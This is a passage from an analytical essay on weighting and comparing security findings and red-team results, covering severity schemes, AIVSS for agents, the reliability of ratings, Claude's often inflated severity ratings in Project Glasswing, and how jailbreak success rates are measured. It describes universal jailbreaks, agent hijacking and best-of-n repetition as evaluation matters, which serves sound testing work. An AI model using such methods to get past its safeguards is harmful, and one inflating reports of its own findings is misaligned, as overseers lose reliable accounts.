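With a = 0.1, f = 0.2 and T = 2, the chance that attackers would have found the flaw first is 15%. It would be 33% if the flaw were ten times easier for both sides to find, and 2% if it were ten times harder. In this model an easy flaw is worth more than a hard one that would do equal damage, because probably nobody would find the hard one while the software is still in use. A finding is worth less if friendly testers would have reached it far sooner than attackers, as with a flaw that the company's own scanner would have flagged the next morning.

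By this reasoning, the most valuable findings are in places where attackers look and friendly testers don't. One such place in Firefox was XPConnect, a component that connects JavaScript to the browser's internal code. Exploited flaws affected XPConnect more often than any other part of Firefox, yet outside researchers seldom reported flaws there. The evidence is thin, since Atefi and colleagues could identify only 18 exploited flaws in Firefox and 37 in Chromium.

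Those few cases also suggest that severity ratings help predict which flaws will be exploited. Among exploited Firefox flaws with a rating, 62.5% were critical, compared with 25.8% of flaws reported by outsiders. If the reported flaws are typical, a critical flaw was about five times as likely to be exploited as a less severe one. Mozilla may have rated flaws more harshly once it knew of attacks, which could explain part of this gap.

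The browser data end in 2022, before AI did much of the searching. In 2026, four teams auditing PHP found the same two critical flaws, and at least some of the teams used AI models. If testers who use similar models tend to find the same flaws, others are now more likely to find a given flaw than the browser data suggest. Attackers may use similar models too, which would raise the chance that a flaw is used. These effects change a finding's worth in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the data which is larger.

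### Four ways to weight findings

A judge who can estimate the three factors for every finding can add up the findings' values. Most judges can't, so they give each severity level a fixed weight. The choice of weights can decide the result, as it does for North and South. North reported 50 low, 9 medium and 1 high finding, and South reported 5 low, 2 medium and 1 critical.

| Scheme | Low | Medium | High | Critical | North | South |
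|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 71 | 13 |
| Geometric points | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 240 | 1,025 |
| Money | $45 | $900 | $18,000 | $270,000 | $28,350 | $272,025 |
| Strict priority | compared last | compared third | compared second | compared first | 0 critical | 1 critical |

Scoring findings with linear points assumes that four low findings are as bad as one critical finding, which is a strong assumption for a scale that looks neutral. Few owners would leave a critical flaw open in exchange for fixing four cosmetic ones. Under this scheme, North's low findings alone score almost four times as many points as South's whole report.

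Geometric points increase by a constant factor at each level. With a factor of ten, South wins easily, and its one critical finding supplies 98% of its score. That makes the result fragile, because if a reviewer lowered the finding one level, to high, South's total would drop from 1,025 to 125 and North would win.

Since the multiplier decides the winner, it helps to know where the result changes. If each level is worth r times the one below, North has 50 + 9r + r² points and South has 5 + 2r + r³. The totals are equal when

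r³ − r² − 7r − 45 = 0

which gives r ≈ 4.6. At r = 4, North leads by 102 to 77, and at r = 5, South leads by 140 to 120. The company no longer has to defend an exact set of weights. It only has to decide whether a step up in severity multiplies the harm by more or less than 4.6.

If harm follows a Pareto distribution with tail index a, and each severity level is ten times rarer than the one below, then each level does 10^(1/a) times as much harm as the one below. This multiplier is 10 when a is 1 and 3.2 when a is 2. The break-even multiplier of 4.6 corresponds to an index of about 1.5, so a lower index, which means a heavier tail, favours South. Allodi's indices, all below 1, would put South far ahead, but they describe attack attempts rather than harm.

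Contests that pay people to audit smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on blockchains, have had to choose actual multipliers. Code4rena, which runs such contests, has used a prize formula that gives a high-severity flaw ten shares and a medium one three. If each of the four severity levels were worth 3.3 times the one below, North would win by 91 to 49. The formula also includes a crude version of the last factor in a report's value. When n people report the same flaw, its total shares shrink to 0.9^(n − 1) of the original number and are split among them, so each of five finders earns about an eighth of what a lone finder would get.

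Of the four schemes, only money gives totals that mean something outside the comparison. The amounts in the table come from the value formula, using invented harm figures of $5,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. The chance of use is 1% for low and medium findings, 2% for high and 3% for critical, and the formula's last factor is always 0.9. If each team had cost $60,000, South's findings would have been worth more than four times its fee, and North's less than half.

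However, precise amounts can give false confidence. South's lead depends almost entirely on the 3% chance that attackers would use its critical flaw. At 0.3%, South's total would be $29,025 and the two teams would be nearly tied. Few people can tell a 3% chance from a 0.3% chance by looking at a flaw, so money totals are best presented as ranges. Bounty prices can't replace these estimates, because prices also reflect the sponsor's budget and what testers will accept.

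Strict priority avoids multipliers. The judge compares critical findings first, looks at high findings only if the critical counts are equal, and so on down. No number of minor findings can outweigh a severe one. Points can reproduce this rule if the gaps between weights are large enough for the number of findings. If a list has no more findings than North's at each level below critical, weights of 1, 51, 510 and 1,020 would work, because one finding at any level would score more than all the less severe findings combined.

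Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillDRE*, measured how often simpler weights violate strict priority, which they adopted as a design choice and not as an estimate of harm. They compared 1,703 pairs of results from a security scanner, each with its own counts of high, medium and low findings. By that rule, equal weights put 107 pairs (about 6%) in the wrong order, and linear weights of 3, 2 and 1 put 13 (under 1%) in the wrong order. The error rate depends on the lists being compared, so the low rate for linear weights shouldn't reassure anyone who uses them. Linear weights fail when a team reports many minor findings, such as North's fifty.

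Under strict priority, one critical finding beats a thousand high-severity ones, even though the thousand would almost certainly do more damage. It suits decisions where a single severe flaw is enough to stop a release. Money is a better measure for comparing the total good that two testers did, if someone can defend the estimates. Geometric points are a reasonable fallback if the judge fixes the multiplier in advance and publishes the break-even value beside the result.

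### Severity scales for AI flaws

These weighting schemes also work for AI systems, but they need severity levels as input, and CVSS rates the severity of AI model flaws poorly. It scores damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon may damage none of these and so score zero. Version 4.0 has a safety metric for physical injury, but it is supplementary and doesn't change the score.

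Agents, the AI systems that act through tools such as email and databases, fit CVSS better because an attacker can use them to steal or destroy data. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has built a scale for them on top of CVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 2026. The scale, called AIVSS, starts from a flaw's CVSS score and adds to it according to how much power the agent has:

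AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

C is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include how freely the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it keeps memories between sessions and whether it can change its own instructions. T reflects how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw, from 0.5 if it is theoretical to 1 if it is under attack. The default is 0.97. M is 1 if the agent has weak defences or none, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

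In one of OWASP's examples, an insider corrupts the database that a public-relations agent relies on, so that the agent leaks company information. The flaw's CVSS score is 5.8, which is medium. The agent's factors add up to 7.5, so the increase is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1, and the final score is 8.9, the top of the high range.

The idea is sound, since the same flaw does more damage in an agent that can act on it. The formula is less convincing as a way to compare findings, because it gives nearly all of them high scores. In the first seven of OWASP's worked examples, CVSS scores between 5.8 and 9.4 become AIVSS scores between 8.9 and 10.0, and six of the seven are rated critical. With factors adding up to 7.5 and the default settings, even a flaw with the lowest nonzero CVSS score, 0.1, gets 7.3. In that case, a judge whose threshold is "high or worse" would count every finding as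 severe.

Strong defences, by contrast, cap the score at 6.7, so no flaw in a well-defended agent can rank above medium, however serious its effects. OWASP describes the 0.67 figure behind this cap as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience. Until then, one opinion about how strong an agent's defences are can move a whole list of findings across the threshold.

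OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores and to treat two scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal. This is good advice, but the AIVSS formula seems inconsistent with it, since the formula multiplies and adds CVSS scores as if the distances between them were meaningful. To compare two testers on the same agent, a judge would do better to rate the harm of each finding directly and record the agent's powers once, as a fact about the target.

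Google has used money instead of points to rate findings. Its bounty for AI products, opened in October 2025, set a top base reward of $20,000 for attacks that make a major product take harmful actions on a user's account or data. It excluded jailbreaks and other methods that only make a model produce forbidden text, and asked people to report those through the products. The reward table therefore measures harm to users' security but does not measure how bad a jailbreak is. A red team that found only jailbreaks would score zero on it, even if one of them revealed dangerous knowledge.

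OpenAI's private biology bounty covers some of what Google left out by paying for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on a whole set of forbidden requests. Paying for reusable methods makes sense because someone who has one can ask a new dangerous question with almost no extra effort, which raises both the chance of use and the harm. Whether a jailbreak is universal is also easier to check than a severity rating, since the method either works on the whole set or it doesn't.

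But the all-or-nothing condition can miss severe flaws. Suppose the set contains ten requests, and answering one of them would do 91 units of harm while answering each of the others would do one. A jailbreak that works only on the most harmful request exposes 91% of the harm, and one that works only on the other nine exposes 9%. Neither works on all ten, so neither meets the condition. The attack success rate ranks them in the wrong order, with 10% for the first and 90% for the second. A judge can avoid this by weighting each request before testing starts, based on how much an answer would add to what an attacker could already find elsewhere.

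## Checking severity ratings and removing duplicates

A weighted score is only as reliable as its severity ratings, and testers usually assign those ratings themselves. South leads North by 1,025 geometric points to 240, but if a reviewer lowered South's one critical finding to high, South's score would fall to 125, putting it behind North.

### Triage, step by step

Triage starts with reproducing the flaw on the same version of the target. This is slow without a working demonstration, especially for reviewers who aren't security specialists. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2025), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...*, surveyed open-source maintainers who had handled bounty reports. The lack of a working exploit or test case came third among the maintainers' difficulties.

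With AI models, luck also affects whether an attack can be reproduced. Suppose an attack must work in at least ten of twenty tries to count as reproduced. An attack that works 60% of the time will fail this test about 13% of the time, and one that works 40% of the time will pass it about 24% of the time. The judge should fix the number of tries in advance, because a tester who can keep repeating the test will eventually pass.

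Next, the reviewer merges reports that share a cause. A workable test is whether one repair would fix all the reported flaws. The merged finding keeps the rating of the most severe report.

A reviewer who hasn't seen the tester's ratings then rates each finding, since seeing them would pull the new rating towards the tester's. The reviewer needs the evidence and the facts about how the owner runs the system, such as who can reach it and with what credentials. The tester's rating should still be on record, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes one way to make later changes to it detectable. For each flaw the company has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details, including the severity rating given by the AI model that found it. Any later change to those details would produce a different code.

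A second rater, also blind, scores a random sample of the findings. The two raters should compare their answers to each question as well as their total scores, since two disagreements can cancel out in the total. NVD's analysts compare answers this way when they re-score other people's ratings. For one flaw, the submitter rated the attack as complex and the loss of confidentiality and integrity as high. NVD's analyst rated the attack as simple, which raises the score, and both losses as low, which reduces it. The analyst gave a reason for each change.

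Some disputes will remain, and the judge should write the rules for settling them before the results come in. Under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic generally accepts the rating given by the software's maintainers, with exceptions, for instance when there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. Maintainers know best how people run their software, but they may also prefer a low rating because it means less urgency and less embarrassment. When a company judges red teams on its own systems, its engineers may have the same bias, so someone with no stake in the system should make the final decision. The rules should also allow a rating to be reconsidered when new evidence appears, as when Calif's exploit showed how dangerous the PHP flaw from 2024 was.

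### How far trained raters agree

Second ratings are necessary because people who use CVSS in their jobs often disagree. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 of them to each score four flaws, from a set of eight common kinds, under version 3.1. The researchers focused on three of the scoring questions that experienced raters had called troublesome.

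Raters agreed least on Scope, which records whether an attack can affect anything beyond the vulnerable component. For each of the five flaws compared, about 60% of raters said no and 40% said yes. Agreement was between 0.04 and 0.08, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means complete agreement. Raters also split 58 to 42 over whether one flaw required a user to do anything, and 70 to 30 over whether an attack on the Chrome browser came over the network. An earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, found that 38% of ratings under version 2 gave a different severity level from NVD's.

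Adding raters doesn't necessarily help. For two of the five flaws, the right answer on Scope is "yes" according to the official guidance, but only about 40% of raters chose it. If three people rate such a flaw independently and the majority answer is used, the chance of getting it right falls from 40% to 35%. Better guidance helps more. Raters who consulted the official documents while scoring did better than others, but about 30% of raters had never read them. Years of experience made no difference. Version 4.0 has since replaced Scope with separate questions about damage to other systems, which may have reduced this disagreement.

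Raters also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of the raters scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity level. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards.

Rating errors inflate the number of severe findings even when a reviewer is equally likely to misrate a minor flaw and a severe one, because most findings are minor. Suppose a tester reports 1,000 minor flaws and 20 severe ones, and a reviewer misrates 5% of each group. The reviewer rates 50 minor flaws as severe and one severe flaw as minor, so the final list has 69 "severe" findings, of which only 19 are actually severe.

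One rater in the study admitted choosing "physical access" arbitrarily to get the low score that seemed right. A rater who has seen the tester's score can just as easily choose answers to match it, which is a good reason to keep that score hidden.

### What happened to an AI model's ratings

AI testers now produce more ratings than people can check. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to find flaws in important software with its model Claude Mythos Preview. As part of this work, Anthropic scans open-source projects and pays six outside security firms to reproduce and re-rate some of the flaws its models report. Its public dashboard of the results (Anthropic, 2026) showed these totals on 2 November 2026.

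| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the reported findings came through the outside firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers without the same independent check, so the reported findings are not simply a subset of the confirmed ones. The last row is uncertain because VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed in the programme's public ledger, and the reason for the gap is unclear.

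The firms rejected few findings but lowered many ratings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so real flaws with inflated ratings were about three times as common as false alarms.

Even fewer findings had public CVE numbers by then. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Echo, a software security company, analyzed these 27 findings.

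| Severity | Mythos Preview | After outside scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Checking changed 14 of the 27 severity ratings, 13 of which had been too high. Only one of the eight critical ratings stayed critical. Steep weights magnify mistakes in the highest ratings, so the corrections cut the total by 72% with geometric weights, from 9,540 points to 2,682, but by only 18% with linear weights, from 85 to 70.

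Anthropic's November comparison looks much better. It covers 1,868 findings that both Claude and an outside firm rated, with Claude's ratings in the rows and the firms' in the columns.

| | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude: high | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude: medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Claude: low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

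Claude and the firms agreed on 88% of the findings, but the firms kept only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, or 56%. Overall, they lowered 169 of Claude's ratings and raised 56. Wunder's raters raised and lowered their own ratings about equally often, whereas Claude's errors were mostly ratings that were too high. Averaging several ratings from the same model would not remove that bias.

In the November comparison, the firms kept 96% of the findings that Claude rated high or critical at one of those two levels. In May, the figure for real flaws was 69%. Claude may have become better at rating, but how the findings were selected probably explains much of the difference. The November comparison includes only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and it gives priority to high and critical ones. A flaw that a firm lowered to medium is therefore less likely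 to be included. If the firms saw Claude's ratings before giving their own, that would also have raised agreement.

Maintainers agreed with Claude's severe ratings less often than the firms did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated by September. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, so the maintainers can have upheld at most 56% of Claude's severe ratings.

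### Why Temporal and MinIO lowered the ratings

Temporal makes software that runs long, multi-step jobs called workflows and keeps different users' workflows in separate areas called namespaces. Claude found that a user in one namespace could interfere with or delete workflows in another, and rated the flaw critical. Temporal scored it 2.3, which is low. NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail* lists what an attacker would need: write access to a namespace on the same group of servers, the victim's workflow identifiers, and a server that gives internal components authority across namespaces. Temporal also judged that an attacker could do only limited damage and could not read any data.

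Claude had found the flaw by reading the code. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), the report sent to Temporal, states that nobody had yet reproduced it on running software. To reproduce it, a reviewer would have had to set up the server in the vulnerable way, and would probably have noticed how much the attack depends on that setup. But 2.3 is Temporal's own score, and NVD had not added one. The flaw also affected Temporal's cloud service under the same conditions, so an independent rater might have chosen a score between the two ratings.

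MinIO makes storage software that can spread data over several machines. Claude rated a flaw in it critical, an outside firm rated it high, and MinIO scored it 6.9, at the top of the medium range. The flaw lets an attacker read files that should be out of reach, but only if the attacker already holds the root credential that the machines use to authenticate each other, according to MinIO's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-XH8F-G2QW-GCM7* (2026) reproduces. Someone with that credential can already do a great deal of harm, so the flaw adds less risk than its description suggests. Anthropic withdrew its published report in August, and its *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026) gives no reason.

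Both disputes were about what an attacker needs before they can use the flaw. Source code often doesn't show this, because it depends on how people install and run the software. Anthropic gives a similar explanation, that Claude lacks the project-specific severity rules that maintainers apply. Outsiders can't check this explanation in detail. Garrity complains in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger gives severity levels without the CVSS answers behind them, so readers can't trace which answers inflated the ratings.

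A company judging North and South knows who can reach its systems and which credentials they hold, so it can give every rater the same facts. It should also make testers list the preconditions of each severe finding, particularly if it pays more for severe findings.

### What counts as a true positive

Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed as real. It includes flaws that someone had already reported. It also includes "won't fix" findings, which are real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to repair, for example because the affected code is hard to reach. Anthropic defends this definition by saying that it has only the firms' verdicts at that stage, because maintainers decide later what to fix. It describes the rate as one proxy for impact, and the number of patches as a more reliable proxy that takes longer to collect.

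VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions the figure, which has risen from 90.8% to 94.2% since May, while about 1,650 ledger entries have turned out to be duplicates and Anthropic has withdrawn another 419. VulnCheck also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, who had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic. The maintainer rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

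These objections mostly concern findings that the outside firms never saw. VulnCheck links the curl reports to OSS Scanner, which Anthropic uses to send maintainers findings that no person has reviewed. The duplicates also seem to have come mainly from unreviewed reports. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports by October. The November dashboard shows 3,225 because, Anthropic says, it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The drop of about 1,700 is close to the number of duplicates.

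So 94.2% may well be accurate for the findings that the firms reviewed, but it is weak evidence about the rest. Even if curl's maintainer confirms all nine undecided reports, only 15 of the 34 (44%) will be real vulnerabilities. One project can't represent 680, but 44% is far enough from 94% to show that nobody should apply the reviewed rate to unreviewed findings.

Echo made the same point about the May figures. Anthropic sends the firms critical and high findings first, so the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, or 17%. The true-positive rate for the whole set would be 16% if every remaining candidate were false and 99% if every one were real. Checking just 200 candidates drawn at random would narrow that range. If reviewers confirmed 140 of them, the rate for the whole set would probably lie between 64%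 and 76%.

Anthropic's forecast has the same weakness. In May the company multiplied the 6,202 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by 62.4%, the share of reviewed findings that had been confirmed, and expected nearly 3,900 severe flaws. If the unreviewed findings are confirmed only half as often, the total is about 2,500.

VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is also questionable. Anthropic defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before triage, so many candidates may not be real flaws. A fairer denominator is the 5,087 findings that maintainers have received. By Anthropic's count, they have patched 12% of those, which is still low. The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the data as early as June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the company's refusal to release details a big problem.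 Anthropic has since published more details, but it still withholds those of each flaw until the maintainer's deadline for fixing it has passed.

### Duplicates

In the ledger, a duplicate is a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic puts flaws that were already known in a different category. The jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, therefore can't mean that other people had found the flaws first, as VulnCheck interprets it. If nearly all the duplicates were among the 5,000 unreviewed reports, about a third of those reports repeated a flaw Anthropic had already found.

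There is separate evidence that other people do find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In the Temporal case, the patch came out on 15 April and Anthropic sent its report on 8 May. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve. The company will therefore cut its wait before publishing severe flaws from 90 days to 30, for reports from January 2027 onwards.

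How to count a repeated finding depends on what the judge wants to know. If one tester reports the same flaw ten times, it counts once. If North and South each find it independently, both should get credit in a comparison of skill. An estimate of how much risk the work removed should still count it once, because the owner has only one flaw to repair. A flaw that the owner had already repaired adds nothing to that estimate, although finding it may have taken skill.

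Counting CVE numbers is a poor substitute for merging findings by cause. At least four findings on Anthropic's dashboard have two CVE numbers each, so a CVE count would include those flaws twice.

Duplicates distort scores most under flat weights. If North's fifty low-severity findings came from only twenty causes, merging them would cut its linear score from 71 to 41, but its geometric score only from 240 to 210. A judge who uses geometric weights should worry more about wrong ratings than about repeated minor findings.

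### Where to spend the checking effort

In the November comparison, with geometric weights, the outside firms' review changed a finding's score by an average of 400 points if Claude had rated it critical, 14 if high and 12 if medium. These averages give a rough idea of how much each check matters, so a judge with limited time should check every finding rated critical.

"The top" includes any finding that would change the winner if its severity rating moved one level. Only two of the 68 findings from North and South qualify. North would win if South's critical finding were rated high instead. North would also win, by 1,140 points to 1,025, if its own high finding were rated critical.

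A larger error in a low rating could change the winner. If one of North's fifty low findings were really critical, North would have 1,239 points and win. Of the 438 findings that Claude had rated medium or low, the outside firms raised 38 to high or critical, including five to critical. The rate among all minor findings is probably lower than this 9%, because Anthropic's ledger over-represents severe ones.

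So the judge should also check a random sample of the findings with lower severity ratings. The same formula that gives the chance that attackers exploit at least one of several flaws also gives the chance that this sample contains at least one underrated finding.

When 5% of the findings are underrated, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. The formula suits long lists. North's list is short, and checking ten of its fifty low-rated findings gives only a one in five chance of including the one that matters.

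Evaluators have time to check a short list in full. Raters in Wunder and colleagues' study typically took five minutes to score a flaw. At that speed, rating North's fifty low-severity findings would take about four hours, while rating Anthropic's 37,966 candidates would take more than 3,000 hours. Reproducing the flaws would take additional time in both cases.

When the sample from a level contains a severe finding, the judge should check the rest of that level, or at least every finding of the same type. Scaling up from the sample is unreliable. If one of ten sampled findings turned out to be critical, multiplication would give North five critical findings and 5,000 extra points from a single observation.

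## Making the comparison fair: target, access, effort and success criteria

What a tester finds depends heavily on the target, so accurate severity ratings are not enough to compare two testers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes expert red teamers looking for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading AI systems released six months apart. They took 10 minutes to find one for the first system using a publicly known weakness, but more than 7 hours for the second, where they had to develop a new jailbreak.

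Suppose a tester who matches these experts gets the first system, a tester twice as fast gets the second, and each has two hours. The slower tester needs ten minutes per jailbreak and can expect to find about twelve. The faster tester needs 3.5 hours on average to find one. If discoveries come at random and at a steady rate, the faster tester has a 56% chance (e^(−2/3.5)) of finding none and wrongly appearing to be the worse of the two.

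In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports running the same automated attacks on four models under the same conditions. It found hundreds of jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Ranking testers by the number of jailbreaks they find could therefore put the same tools first or last, depending on the model tested.

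### What has to match

Two testers given "the same model" may have tested different versions of it. Ahmad and colleagues list four versions that red teamers might receive: a model without safeguards, one with some, one with nearly all, and the released product, which also detects misuse and acts against it. Findings from an early version may be obsolete by release. The judge should record the exact version and keep it fixed until both testers finish.

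It also helps to know how the target behaves when nobody attacks it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports how often a model gives unsafe answers to plain requests and how often it does so under attack. If those figures are 30% and 35%, the attack has added five percentage points. CSET suggests also including a version of the model without safeguards to see how much difference they make.

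A fair comparison also requires that both testers have the same access to the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) estimates that open-weight models, whose weights (internal parameters) anyone can download, are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Someone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring. A judge can't correct for this by dividing that tester's findings by 15, because the advantage surely varies between models.

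The scope of a test can affect its results as much as the choice of model. Davies reports that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. If a contract only says "test the model's safety", a tester can spend the whole budget on the easy categories. The contract should also say which parts of the system to test, since a tester confined to the model cannot find flaws in how it exchanges data with other services.

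Equal effort is harder to define. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 automated attacks by how many requests each sent to the target. When attacks on one Llama model were limited to five requests per harmful goal, one method succeeded on 60.5% of the goals and another on 43.5%. With a limit of 100 requests, the first succeeded on 91.5% and the second on 96.0%. The first would be more dangerous against a service that quickly bans suspicious accounts, and the second against one that lets people keep trying.

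He and colleagues count requests because every attack on a closed model has to send them and anyone can count them. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead counts computing operations, including those of the target, the attacker's own AI model and the program that grades the answers. This puts very different methods on one scale, but outsiders usually can't count these operations for closed models. The two measures can also give different results. The method in *Fair ASR* that needed the fewest requests, 3.9 on average, relied heavily on a separate AI model to prepare them. Anyone comparing tests should record both measures, and paid hours when people do the testing.

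The testers also need the same rule for success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated graders the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One grader made Llama 3 look more vulnerable than Llama 2 (7.7% against 3.5%), and another made it look safer (1.9% against 4.4%). A human annotator found little difference between the models. Some of the graders' disagreement was error, since the first one flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The rest came partly from different ideas of harm. Researchers often leave these unstated, and 23 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed gave no definition.

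A good success criterion names an outcome that someone can check, such as a completed payment. *GreyZone* (2026) recommends also recording how far each attempt got, without counting partial progress as success. For example, an attack that persuades an agent to look for a password but never obtains it counts only as partial progress.

### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) treats a reported attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. A threat model defines that probability by specifying what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions they work under, such as their access and resources. Two rates can be compared only if their underlying probabilities are comparable and each rate measures its own probability accurately. Similarly, a new drug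 isn't shown to be better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on a Llama 2 model. One method scored 0.89 and the other 0.31, but the first had 392 tries at each harmful request (eight responses under each of 49 text-generation settings), while the second had one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

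To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, they reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 requests, drawing 49 responses to each request under every setting. The success rate for single responses stayed near 0.2 except under the most random settings. When one success in 49 was enough, the rate rose as the settings made the responses more random. Randomness barely changed the average chance of success per response, but it gave many requests that would otherwise have failed a small chance on each try, making at least one success in 49 more likely.

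They then put 160 supposedly harmful questions to the smaller model without any jailbreak, asking each one 50 times with a very random sampling setting. They counted a question as a success if any of the 50 answers was judged harmful, and the success rate was 0.83. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods had scored 0.88 on that model and most had scored below 0.6. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different graders, but a jailbreaking method is weak evidence of skill if it can't clearly outperform repeating the plain question.

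Ten of the questions concerned political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's rules. A tester can score well on such a set without making the model do anything harmful.

The chance that at least one of several tries succeeds follows the same formula as the chance that attackers exploit at least one of several flaws. An attack that works on 2% of independent tries has a 2% chance of success with one try and an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of at least one success in 100 tries. North could therefore report 2% and South 87% even if they used the same attack.

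But the formula assumes that all goals are equally hard, so it shouldn't be used to convert every single-try rate. The three attacks below each succeed on 2% of single tries.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every goal | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 4% for half the goals, 0% for the rest | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| 100% for 2% of goals, 0% for the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

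A judge who sees only the 2% figure can't tell which row applies, so testers should share the result of every attempt at every goal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends plotting success against the number of attempts, which shows the risk from both a single attempt and a persistent attacker.

### Errors in grading

Even two rates with the same definition can mislead if the grader makes more mistakes on one target than on the other. The rate it will report, on average, is

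measured rate = d × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where d is the share of real successes that the grader detects and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each of two systems really work and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader detects 76% of successes on the first system and 90% on the second, with false alarm rates of 16% and 30%.

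Real graders have this problem. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compares its grader with human reviewers. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the grader missed 21 of 85 successes and counted 4 of 87 failures as successes. On GPT-5.5, it counted 2 of 100 failures as successes, and there were no real successes to miss. If half of all attacks on Gemini worked, this grader would count about 40% as successes, making the model look safer than it is.

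A judge who knows the error rates can reverse the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (d − f)

For Gemini this gives (0.40 − 0.046) / (0.753 − 0.046), or 50%. The correction is imprecise because the grader's miss rate was estimated from only 85 successes. The true miss rate could plausibly be from 17% to 35%, which puts the corrected figure between 45% and 58%. People should therefore check a sample of graded responses from each target and each tester, since a grader may also misjudge one tester's style of attack more often than another's.

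### Successes of unequal severity

An attack success rate counts a trivial success and a disastrous one equally. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) graded what hijacked AI agents did on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions). In 50 trials on GPT-4o mini, a defence cut the attack success rate from 48% to 40%. But trials at the two worst levels rose from one to three, while those at level 4, where harm reaches other people, fell from 30 to 24.

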